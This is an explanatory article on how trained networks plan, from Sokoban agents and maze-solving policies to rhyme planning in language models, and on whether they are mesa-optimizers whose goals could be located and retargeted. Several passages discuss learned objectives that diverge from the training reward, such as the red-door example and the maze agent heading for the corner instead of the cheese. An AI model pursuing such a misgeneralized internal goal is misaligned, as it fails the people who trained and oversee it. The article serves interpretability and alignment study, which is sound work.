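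If the network searched in the same way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found at most a weak link between the two. They took this as a sign that the network works differently from A*, but it is not strong evidence against search in general. The small level from the beginning shows how much A*'s effort depends on its estimate:

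```
######
# $ .#
#   $#
#  @.#
######
```

The fatal push takes two moves. It puts one box on a target and leaves the other box two squares from its nearest target, which is the one already occupied. Adding this estimate of 2 to the two moves gives a total of 4. The correct first push takes four moves and also leaves an estimate of 2, for a total of 6. A* therefore explores the hopeless position first, because its estimate ignores walls and allows two boxes to share a target. On a larger board, A* may examine thousands of positions that a method with better rules of thumb would never consider.

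The network's thinking time increases with the length of the shortest solution, as described earlier. This fits a process that extends all its routes at once, because the running time of such a process depends mainly on how long the routes are, whereas the work A* does depends on how many alternatives look promising.

### When the longer route wins

The agent usually pushes a box along the shortest route. This could be because it tracks each route's length, or because it finishes planning short routes sooner. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using a level where a box could reach a target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right.

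In ordinary play, the shorter route is completed first. Under the simplified corridor rule used earlier, a route gains one square at each end per tick, so a 7-square route is complete at tick 4 and a 13-square route at tick 7. By tick 7, the shorter route has had time to suppress the longer one.

The researchers removed the head start by writing both routes into the hidden state before the game began, each ending two squares short of the target. The network extended both routes to the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activity. The winner-takes-all mechanism then removed the shorter route and left the longer one, which had 13 squares.

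They repeated the test with three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one. This time the agent chose the short route.

The route lengths were the same in both tests, but a single missing square reversed the outcome. A network that chose by length would have kept the 7-square route both times. The preference for short routes therefore seems to come from how fast plans spread, not from a stored measure of length. Similarly, water poured into a maze reaches the nearest exit first, although nothing measures the distance.

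The choice also depends on the strength of each route's activity, not just on speed. In the first test, both routes had the same distance left to cover, so strength decided between them. The researchers attributed the long route's advantage to the kernels that extend a route straight ahead. The second test also shows that the network was not simply biased towards the left.

The experiment covers one level and two starting states that the researchers created, so it does not show how often the network makes such a choice by itself. The tests with removed walls suggest that this can happen without editing the hidden state, since the Cambridge agent kept its old route in two of those five levels when a shorter one opened.

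An earlier result seems to conflict with this, since the network gave up an imposed roundabout route as soon as the editing stopped. But the researchers edited only the square the box was on at each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested that the rest of the hidden state still held contradictory information, which may have let the simpler plan recover. In the longer-path experiment, by contrast, the long route was almost complete from the start.

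### What the network compares

In the winner-takes-all contest, rival plans are present at the same time and a mechanism selects between them. The 2024 study had found neither, and the earlier probe was poorly suited to finding them because it assigns only one label to each square, so it cannot show two directions competing there.

Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs. Setting the network beside A* shows where the likeness is close and where it is not:

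| Part | A* | FAR.AI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Positions of the player and every box | Planned directions at each square |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Extension kernels, together with stop signals |
| Choice of what to extend | The position with the lowest estimated total | All routes at once, with a preference for going straight |
| Choice of plan | The fewest moves | The strongest activity |

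The last row is the most disputed. A value function normally estimates the reward that will follow from a position or an action. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in the path channels plays a similar role, because it rises or falls along a whole route and determines which route survives.

The likeness is only partial. Activity reflects whether a route connects and how strongly the kernels support it, but not how long the route is, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The same activity also serves as the plan, so the network has no separate score that it could apply to an arbitrary plan. No one has found a mechanism that ranks two complete solutions to a level, such as two orders for delivering the boxes.

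By the 2024 definition, the network generates competing partial plans and selects among them, but the only evaluation researchers have traced is whether a route works and how strongly it connects. It is reasonable to call this a search for a workable route, but the evidence does not support calling it a search for the best plan. The 2025 paper was first titled *Interpreting Learned Search*. Its published title is easier to defend because it names path channels and plan extension kernels instead of search.

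### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI made the bolder claim that their work settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, because they had found one. Earlier, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had argued that transformers, the networks behind most language models, carry out a form of linear regression internally. The FAR.AI team considered that "hardly agentic".

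Their argument rests on the planning process and the learned value function, which is their term for the activity in the path channels. They note that this function, unlike the training reward, ignores length. They call the difference benign, and it is small in the 13-square example, where six extra pushes lower the reward by 0.6 points. It is still a simple case of a network following a different criterion from the one its training rewarded, although the two criteria usually agree.

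Whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. The team describes a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The DRC fits that description well, because it works out how to get boxes onto targets and revises its plan when a route fails.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, define an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. The DRC only partly meets the search requirement, for the reasons above. Path activity is a doubtful candidate for the explicit objective, because it records how well a particular route has connected and cannot be applied to other plans as a general standard.

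The critic's estimate of future reward cannot influence which route the network keeps during play, because it never returns to the recurrent layers. It does help shape the network's weights during training.

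## Does the planning carry over to larger puzzles, other networks and other games?

The planning partly carries over. The recurrent layers of FAR.AI's agent can solve a few puzzles almost four times the area of those in training, although their plans fade on very long routes. Other networks trained on Sokoban form similar plans, including networks with no memory. Evidence from other games is more limited. Researchers have mostly made predictions from the agents' activations, without editing those activations to test whether the agents use the information.

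### Running the network on a bigger board

Every training level had 10×10 squares and four boxes. A network could do well on such levels by learning patterns specific to them, such as the usual distance between a box and a target. Relying on those patterns would hurt its performance on larger boards, while a rule such as "a box pushed right ends up one square to the right" works on a board of any size.

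The encoder and the ConvLSTM layers can run on a board of any size because they apply the same kernels at every square. The final network takes 3,200 inputs, 32 channels from each of 100 squares, and has a separate weight from each input to each of its 256 internal units. It can't run on a board larger than 10×10 because these 819,200 weights don't cover the additional squares.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final network with action probes, which choose a move as follows.

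1. For each of the four moves, a linear probe reads the 32 channels of layer 3 at one square and gives a score for that move. It repeats this at every square.
2. Three numbers summarise each move's scores: their average, the highest score, and the share of squares with a positive score.
3. A weighted sum of the three numbers, plus a constant for that move, gives a total. The agent makes the move with the highest total.

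The replacement has only 135 parameters: 128 in the probes (4 × 32), three weights for the summaries and four constants. It can be this simple because the pooled next-action channels already spread the chosen move across the whole board. The average has by far the largest weight of the three summaries, and the average of a signal that fills the board stays the same when the board grows.

The researchers fitted the replacement to copy the original network's choices on 3,000 training levels. On medium validation levels, it made the same choice 77.9% of the time. If every disagreement ruined the level, the agent would complete a 30-move solution about once in 1,800 attempts. Most disagreements must therefore do little harm, perhaps because two moves are equally good or the agent can recover. Some failures on larger boards may come from the probes, so the results probably understate how well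 the recurrent layers plan.

### Size and difficulty

The test levels came from collections that Borgar Þorsteinsson had published online. The agent had up to 1,000 steps for the large ones.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides over 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |
| One side over 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Within 10×10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |

The network could thus plan on boards it had never seen, but it failed more than half of the levels that were no larger than the ones it trained on. These collections are often much harder than Boxoban, so the solve rate falls because of difficulty as well as size.

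The results for separate collections help to distinguish the effect of board size from that of difficulty. The network solved about half of the 110 levels with both sides over 10 in three fairly easy collections, *Sokoban Jr. 1*, *Sokoban Jr. 2* and *Simple sokoban*, but only about 1% of the other levels of that size. It failed all 40 levels of *Nabokosmos*, although none has both sides over 10. Board size alone therefore doesn't determine whether the network can solve a level.

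The largest levels the network solved measure 14×27 and 18×21. Each has 378 squares, compared with 100 in training. In most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and further steps did not, but the network solved one *XSokoban* level only after 128 steps.

### Why long routes fail

Taufeeque and colleagues tested route length separately from difficulty by building zig-zag levels, where the network has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is simple but long. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

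The study of path channels by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), first published as *Interpreting learned search*, found that on a 40×40 level, the activity in the box channels weakened as the route grew. The plan therefore could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, even with more time. Training had made the kernels only as strong as a 10×10 board required.

The researchers tried to repair this by multiplying two sets of weights by a constant, a method they call weight steering. These weights are the kernels applied to the output of the layer below and to each layer's own previous output, B and C in the equations given earlier. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved the dead-end level described earlier at 40×40, while the original network solved that level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

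An example with invented numbers shows why a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose each square of a route receives 0.8 times the activity of the square before it. After 15 squares, 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035 of the original activity remains, which may be too weak to affect anything. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor per square to 0.96, so 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.54 remains. The signal still fades, falling to about 0.04 after 80 squares. The repaired network's plans likewise fade on much larger levels.

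Multiplying the weights by 1.4 instead makes the factor per square 1.12. Activity then grows along every route until the gates limit it, and a negative signal from a wall may no longer be enough to undo a wrong turn. The real network failed in a similar way at 1.4. On the 40×40 level, its plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activity elsewhere changed erratically at every step. One passage in the paper gives 1.4 as the factor that solves this level, but the detailed account gives 1.2, and the failure at 1.4 suggests that 1.2 is correct.

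The repair strengthens signals the network already uses, without adding any new rule about how boxes move. The rules for extending a route therefore seem to carry over to larger boards, but the original strength of the signals suits the boards used in training. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

Distance may also affect the network's rules of thumb. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain this tendency.

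### Four more training runs

The detailed account of kernels and path channels comes from one network, whose structure could have been an accident of its random starting weights. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, which they had trained from different random starting weights.

Labelling every channel by hand again would have taken too long, so an automatic test assigned the labels. It measured how well each channel's activity distinguished squares where a box or the agent would later move in a given direction from squares where it would not. This measure, called AUC, is the probability that the channel is more active at a randomly chosen square of the first kind than at one of the second. A channel received a label if its AUC was above 95%.

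The four networks each had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels, and all had both short-term and long-term channels. The forward and backward extension kernels also appeared in all four when averaged over box channels. The evidence for competition between directions is slightly less consistent, because the paper's text reports the expected pattern in "most" of the networks, while a caption reports it in all of them.

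The counts are approximate. On the original network, the automatic test found 31 box channels, whereas the researchers had identified 20 by hand, and its F1 score for finding box and agent channels was 73.7%. The comparison also covers only the networks' structure, not the effects of editing them. Still, a similar mechanism developed in all five training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

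### Fewer layers, or fewer ticks

DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs each for three ticks per move, which makes nine layer updates. Bush and colleagues trained two other networks that make nine updates per move. DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once each. FAR.AI trained a much smaller network, DRC(1,1), which makes only one update per move.

| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Extra medium levels solved with thinking time |
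|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 2.003 billion | 89.4% | 5.8% |
| DRC(1,9) | 100 million | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1) | 100 million | 94.2% | 5.3% |
| DRC(3,3), FAR.AI | 2.003 billion | 99.3% | 4.7% |

The FAR.AI networks had six thinking steps and the Cambridge ones had five. Probes could read future box pushes in all four designs, and the plans became more accurate during thinking time. The designs are hard to rank because their training lengths differed.

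In DRC(1,1), the probe for box directions reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted near-future pushes well and distant ones less well. With more thinking time, DRC(3,3) solves levels with longer solutions, but DRC(1,1) does not. Extra time therefore seems to improve DRC(1,1)'s short plans without letting it make longer ones. Some of this weakness may come from FAR.AI's training, because its DRC(1,1) learned less reliably than the one Guez and colleagues trained.

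A better plan doesn't always lead to more solved levels. During five thinking steps, DRC(1,9) completes 45 ticks and its plan becomes more accurate, but it solves only 0.8% more medium levels. Edits based on the probes still redirected this agent, especially in levels with two paths for the agent.

DRC(9,1) is close to an ordinary recurrent network, since it makes one pass through its layers per move. Its plan takes more moves to form. Probes read box directions well only at layers 6 to 8, and agent directions only at layers 8 and 9, so this network also seems to plan for the boxes before the agent. Edits to a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggested the network changes its box plans at layer 6 and only keeps a record of them afterwards.

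A plan of this kind can therefore form without repeated ticks within a move. But all these networks keep their hidden state from one move to the next, so we can't tell from them whether a network needs memory to form such a plan.

### Planning without memory

A ResNet has no hidden state to carry over, so it must work out its plan again at every move. FAR.AI's ResNet has nine blocks of layers. Taufeeque and colleagues gave a probe the activations from all nine blocks, and it predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3). The two tests trained their probes on different levels, so the small gap is weak evidence of a difference between the networks. The ResNet probe could also predict about 80% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

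No single layer of the ResNet contained that whole plan. Probes on individual layers reached at most 63.9%, with the best results in the early and middle layers. Different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The ResNet has no memory, so, as expected, the plan did not become more accurate as the game went on.

FAR.AI's results show only that the ResNet's activity predicts the moves. Bush and colleagues also edited the activations of a 24-block ResNet they had trained. Their probes for box directions improved until about layer 10, and their probes for agent directions improved until about layer 16, which again suggests that the network plans for the boxes first.

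In one example, the ResNet's early layers planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could reach only that target, and later layers changed the plan to send the other box elsewhere. The DRC makes similar corrections over several ticks. However, in two of the four illustrated levels, the ResNet had no successful plan by layer 10.

Edits worked well at the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggested that the network drafts its plan in the first layer and then refines it, which would make an early edit especially effective. They had to make the edits four times as strong as in DRC(3,3) to get these results.

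A network can thus refine a plan over its layers instead of over time. The ResNet's fixed number of layers limits how much it can refine a plan for each move, whereas a recurrent network can continue an unfinished plan at the next move.

### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) to play Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. If it eats a "power pill", the ghosts flee and the agent can eat them for the next 20 turns.

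The researchers first looked for Agent Approach Direction, which had worked in Sokoban, and found little sign of it. After trying other concepts, they had more success with a version limited to the next 16 steps. A probe reading a single square could predict whether the agent would visit that square within 16 steps, but it needed the surrounding squares to predict the direction as well. The network may therefore store only which squares the agent will visit, or it may spread information about directions over several neighbouring squares.

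The predicted squares usually formed connected paths, and these developed over time, as in Sokoban. But the plans often led to a nearby pill or, after the agent had eaten a pill, to a ghost, and did not extend to the end of the game. The agent also changed large parts of its plans and seemed to consider several at once. This makes sense because the ghosts move, so a detailed long-term plan would soon be out of date.

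Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. The F1 scores were fairly low, and the researchers found their concept by trial and error and did not test it by editing the network. They also did not establish whether paths grow backward from a pill, as they do from a target in Sokoban.

### An agent that forages

The networks so far all keep their activations in the shape of the board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose memory is a plain list of 512 numbers in a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in ForageWorld, a 96×96 arena, while seeing only a 9×11 window of it.

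The trained agents first explored widely and then returned to places where they had found food. They preferred places they had visited recently, where they had seen many prey and met few predators. A version without recurrence did much worse, so this behaviour depends on memory, but it may not require predicting the future.

To look for such a prediction, the researchers trained linear decoders, which are like probes but predict a number instead of a label. The decoders predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from the GRU's current state better than chance.

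This result depends on an extra training task. Besides learning from reward, the network learned to report its current position relative to where it had started. When the researchers removed this task, the decoders no longer did better than chance. The abstract of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (NeurIPS) attributes the planning-like behaviour "purely" to "emergent dynamics". That description does not fit the decoding results, which required directly training the network to track its position.

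The network might also predict its future position without a plan. An agent near the edge of the arena can only stay there or move inward, and these agents often returned to their starting point, so the current position alone could be enough to predict the future one better than chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the hidden state to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, the kind of test that was decisive in Sokoban.

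### How much depends on the grid

A push in Sokoban moves a box one square, which is also how far a kernel passes information in one layer. Because of this match, extension kernels can take the form that Taufeeque and colleagues found, and researchers can read a plan one square at a time.

The experiments with other Sokoban networks vary the number of ticks and layers and even remove the memory, but every network is convolutional, so they cannot show whether a network without a grid would learn to plan in the same way. The closest comparison is the ordinary LSTM that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban, which did not improve when given extra thinking time. That suggests the grid matters, although a network could form a plan without being able to use extra time to improve it. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm.

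Drafting a plan and then correcting it seems to depend less on the grid. DRC networks do this over ticks and moves, and the ResNet does it over layers. Any network with enough successive steps of computation could in principle do this too, even if its plan did not look like a map.

Finding such a plan would require different probes. Bush and colleagues give the example of Breakout, a game in which the player uses a bouncing ball to knock bricks out of a wall. An agent might plan which bricks to remove with its next ten hits. Researchers could train probes to predict those bricks, watch whether a planned hole through the wall takes shape, and then edit the plan to make the agent open the hole somewhere else. If the network had no map-like layout, each probe would have to read a whole layer at once. The probe would then need many more weights, making it harder to tell whether the network or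 the probe had computed the plan.

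## What would show that a goal is separate from the search, and has any network shown it?

Researchers have redirected several trained networks by editing what looks like a goal inside them, but no one has found a network that plans equally well for any goal written into it. The successful edits mostly involve the kinds of goals the network was trained on. Some may have changed the network's representation of its surroundings rather than its goal.

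### The idea of a goal slot

A goal slot would be a part of a network that holds the network's goal, so that someone could change the goal without changing the search. The idea draws on two works about AI safety.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal in the paper's sense because it doesn't search for ways to do so. A mesa-optimizer does search, and its mesa-objective is the standard it uses to choose between options. Training keeps whatever mesa-objective happens to earn a high reward.

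Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so the agent could learn either goal. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach something red would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

The example suggests that skill and objective can vary independently, but this doesn't require a separate slot for the objective. A network could represent its objective explicitly and still depend on it in so many places that no single edit would replace it.

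John Wentworth's proposal in the blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) depends on the stronger claim. He assumes that an advanced AI system will contain a general-purpose search and an internal concept of something we want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. Researchers would find both and set the search's input to that concept. They would no longer have to worry about which objective training had produced, because they could overwrite it.

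Wentworth listed several problems with this plan. Someone still has to choose the right target, and a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous in a superintelligent system. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was only partly formed.

Wentworth used "general-purpose search" to mean a process that accepts any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. A route planner, for example, accepts a destination and returns a route. Wentworth expected training to produce such a process because hard problems break into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner may first look for a route to San Francisco, and it can reuse the same search only if that search accepts different destinations.

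### Swapping the goal of a textbook planner

The search algorithm A\*, introduced earlier, is a useful model case because its designers kept its parts separate. It always continues from the position n with the lowest total

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g counts the moves made so far and h estimates those still to go. It stops when a position passes the goal test.

In a corridor with squares numbered from −10 to 10, a walker starts on square 0 and the goal is on square 10. The estimate is the distance to the goal, h(n) = |10 − n|. Every square from 0 to 10 has f = 10, and the squares to the left of 0 have higher values, so A\* examines 11 squares and reaches the goal.

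If we change the goal test to square −10 but leave the estimate alone, the right half still has f = 10, while the squares to the left have 12, 14, 16 and so on. A\* therefore examines the whole right half before any square on the left, and the new goal is the last of the 21 squares it examines. If it could examine only 15, it would get no further than square −4.

The goal test was easy to replace, but the planner performed worse because the estimate h was still written for the old goal. On a map with several routes, a wrong estimate can make A\* return a longer route than necessary, because A\* guarantees the shortest route only if h never overestimates.

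The problem disappears if h is the distance from n to whichever square is currently the goal. Changing the goal then updates both the test and the estimate. Whether someone can retarget a planner therefore depends on whether its rules of thumb take the goal as an input.

### The case against retargeting

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this problem in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A network that can do only 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so finding a good plan depends mostly on generating good candidates. If someone replaced only the standard for choosing among them, the network would still generate candidates suited to the old goal. Shah added that nobody knows how to write the equivalent of h for a goal as complicated as those in Wentworth's plan.

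Wentworth answered that a planner can generate its own estimates by relaxation, which means solving the problem with some constraints left out. For example, a planner that ignores the walls of a maze can easily calculate the distance to any square. That estimate depends on the environment but works for many goals.

Shah then asked why training would produce such a general search in a system that only ever has one goal, when shortcuts built for that goal would be faster. Wentworth replied that the search has to accept many goals because it calls itself on smaller problems. The edit should change only the "outermost call", the goal that all the smaller ones serve. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this, but still expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search.

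Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search could in principle pursue a different aim, such as having as many pawns as possible. But its methods for judging positions are all designed for winning, so it would play poorly at the new aim without new methods. In reply, someone conceded this for narrow programs but argued that the most dangerous systems will be general.

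A search could be worth finding even if nobody can retarget it. Another comment suggested that researchers who could read a network's objective early in training could restart with different settings until they got the objective they wanted.

Much of this dispute depends on how varied the goals were in training. A network that always pursues the same goal gains nothing by treating it as an input, except when solving smaller problems requires it.

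### Three things called a goal

In Sokoban, the word "goal" can refer to where the targets are in this puzzle, to the rule that boxes belong on targets, or to preferences such as a short solution. A\* keeps them in different places, and the DRC's training treated them differently too:

| Meaning of "goal" | Where A\* keeps it | Did it change between training levels? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the targets are | In the data that the goal test and the estimate use | Yes |
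| Boxes belong on targets | In the goal test and the form of the estimate | No |
| Short solutions are better | In g, which adds a cost for each move | No |

Training therefore rewards a Sokoban network for treating the target positions as an input, but provides no comparable reward for keeping the rule or the step penalty replaceable.

The estimate described earlier for Sokoban, the distance from each box to its nearest target, has the same limits. It adapts automatically when the targets move, but if the task were to line the boxes up along a wall, it would be useless and someone would have to write a new one.

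If a network pushes boxes to the targets wherever they are, that shows only that it uses the board, which any competent player must do. If researchers can send a box to an ordinary floor square by editing the network's activations, that shows the planner uses an internal record of target positions. But the edit leaves in place the rule that boxes go on targets, and retargeting in Wentworth's sense would mean replacing that rule.

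### Four tests

Evidence for a goal slot should pass four tests.

1. **Location.** Researchers can identify activations or weights that hold the goal, and these predict the goal better than the network's input does.
2. **Redirection.** Editing them moves the network's behaviour towards the new goal, and random edits of similar size do not.
3. **Competence.** The network pursues the new goal about as well as if it had received that goal in the ordinary way, including in the steps that lead up to it.
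4. **Novelty.** The edit also works for goals unlike those in training.

The first two tests apply the earlier distinction between reading a plan with probes and steering it with edits. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that write rhymes.

If the A\* planner kept its old estimate, it would pass the redirection test but could still fail the competence test. The novelty test distinguishes a slot that can hold new goals from a switch between a few goals the network has already learned.

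The tests also assume that the network uses search. If it instead reaches its goals by simple reactions, an edit may redirect it without showing anything about how a planner stores goals.

### The maze agent and its cheese

The best-known attempt to edit a goal in a trained agent involves a network that looks for cheese in mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it with rewards, always placing the cheese in the 5×5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, much like the agent in the red-door example.

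Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first asked whether they could predict this choice. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should make no difference to an agent that plans along the paths. But leaving that distance out of the prediction lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence about how the agent works.

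They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16×16 activations. They identified 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was. To test these, they copied the 11 channels' activations from one maze into a run on another. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

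A new cheese position often calls for the same turn, so the 40% is not a success rate. The 11% arises either because the channels carry some information besides the position of the cheese or because copying them disturbs the network a little.

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed one of 32,768 activations, setting a single square of channel 55 to 5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze.

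To measure this for every square, they multiplied the probabilities that the agent assigned to each correct step on the path there, and took the root that corrects for the number of steps t:

P = (π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(a_t))^(1/t).

On 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are averages per step, so on a ten-step path, 0.647 would mean about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking the path without a wrong or wasted step, and 0.695 would mean about 2.6%. The agent may still arrive after a detour, so the figures don't measure how often it eventually arrived.

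The edits worked less well the further a square was from the path to the top right corner, although they raised the score at every distance. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other mechanisms for tracking cheese, which they had not found.

The maze agent passes the location and redirection tests but only partly passes the competence test, because the edits worked less well than real cheese. The result on novelty is mixed: the agent went to places where it had never found cheese in training, but each new goal was still a square to walk to. The agent was also still drawn to the corner, which is hard to reconcile with one slot holding one goal.

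It is also unclear whether the 11 channels represent a goal or a perception. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations on a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and in several mazes had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly the agent pursues cheese, we might expect adding it to increase that pursuit, unless it was already as strong as it could be. The results fit better with the vector being a record of where the cheese is.

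The researchers also didn't show that the network searches. Their mazes have no loops, so the agent never has to choose between routes to the same goal.

### The network that fills dead ends

Another maze network has a clearer algorithm but a much narrower range of goals. In early 2023, before FAR.AI's work on Sokoban, one of its researchers trained a recurrent convolutional network on pictures of 9×9 mazes with two marked squares. The network learned from correct solutions, rather than reward, to paint the path between the marked squares white and everything else black.

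The researcher then ran it on a 33×33 maze and looked at its output after each of 40 rounds of computation. It seemed to work as follows.

1. The network marks dead ends as negative and the two marked squares as positive.
2. In each round, both kinds of mark spread along the corridors.
3. At a junction, the spreading stops until marks have arrived from all branches but one.
4. If all the marks that arrived are negative, the junction becomes negative too. If any is positive, the junction becomes positive, and the spreading continues.

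The squares that remain positive at the end form the path. The method can connect any two squares in a maze without loops, so the endpoints are a true input, and the network handled a maze far larger than those in training. In a maze with loops, filling dead ends would leave several routes open, with no way to pick the shortest. The network also can only connect two points.

This example shows a replaceable goal, where "goal" means only a location. The researcher called the network technically a learned optimizer, but thought its goals were too limited for it to be useful in studying more capable optimizers. The account is provisional because it is based on the pictures the network produced, not on examining its weights or editing its activations.

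### Replacing a planned rhyme

Language models give the clearest evidence that editing a goal can change the steps that lead to it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers found that features (patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They suppressed these features and added one for "green" from another poem. The last word changed only when they made this edit at the line break.

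It also changed the rest of the line. In one poem about moonlight, the original second line described a peaceful night. With "green" added, the model wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about a rabbit's path. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

Claude therefore passes the redirection test, and often the competence test, though some of the lines are strained, such as one about a chatbot that tries to be "helpful and green". The new words also break the rhyme, since "green" does not rhyme with "light". The edit replaced the word that the model was writing towards, and there was no sign that the model still applied the rule that lines should rhyme. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

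In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) drew on this study for the strict standard mentioned earlier, which requires that a planned word also shape the words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest task was to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model in the study did this reliably. Switching off its features for the planned word made it less likely to write "an".

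Hanna and Ameisen edited features at the end of a couplet's first line, weakening those for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a new one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. It normally rhymed correctly 60% of the time, but comparing the two rates makes the edit look more effective than it was, because they tested the edit only on couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly.

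They then checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and edited lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the edited line did not prepare for that rhyme any better than the original did. The models passed the redirection test for couplets but mostly failed the competence test.

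Similarly, in the simpler task, models steered towards a planned noun often wrote the noun but seldom wrote the "a" or "an" that should come before it.

Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models have separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks. That is evidence against a general search that can take different goals, at least in models of this size. However, planning improved with size, and today's leading models are far more capable. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simple steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models, so the redirection result is not limited to Claude and Qwen.

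### Goals in more recent agents

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. Probes found an internal map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with it. This is evidence about location only. The map was also nonlinear, so the probes may have computed some of this information themselves rather than reading it from the model.

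*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a direct, small-scale attempt at Wentworth's plan. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by reward to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and many achievements depend on earlier ones. The author hoped that such a game would encourage the agent to develop a general ability to plan for different goals.

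Probes could predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. Probes given only the game state did just as well, because the surroundings and the player's possessions usually show what to do next. This left little room for the agent's probes to do better, so the comparison alone can't rule out an internal goal. But using the probes to steer the agent also failed to make it pursue other goals.

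Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on twelve different rewards, such as one only for killing cows or one only for making torches. The author transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, were enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy. When the author transplanted two sets at once, the agent usually pursued both goals.

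The agent thus passes the redirection and competence tests for the goals tried. It fails the novelty test because each goal needed its own training run before anyone knew which weights to move. A goal slot would accept a new goal without that training. The author thought the transplants probably strengthened existing reactions, such as a tendency to mine nearby coal, and found no sign of long-term planning that someone could redirect to a new goal.

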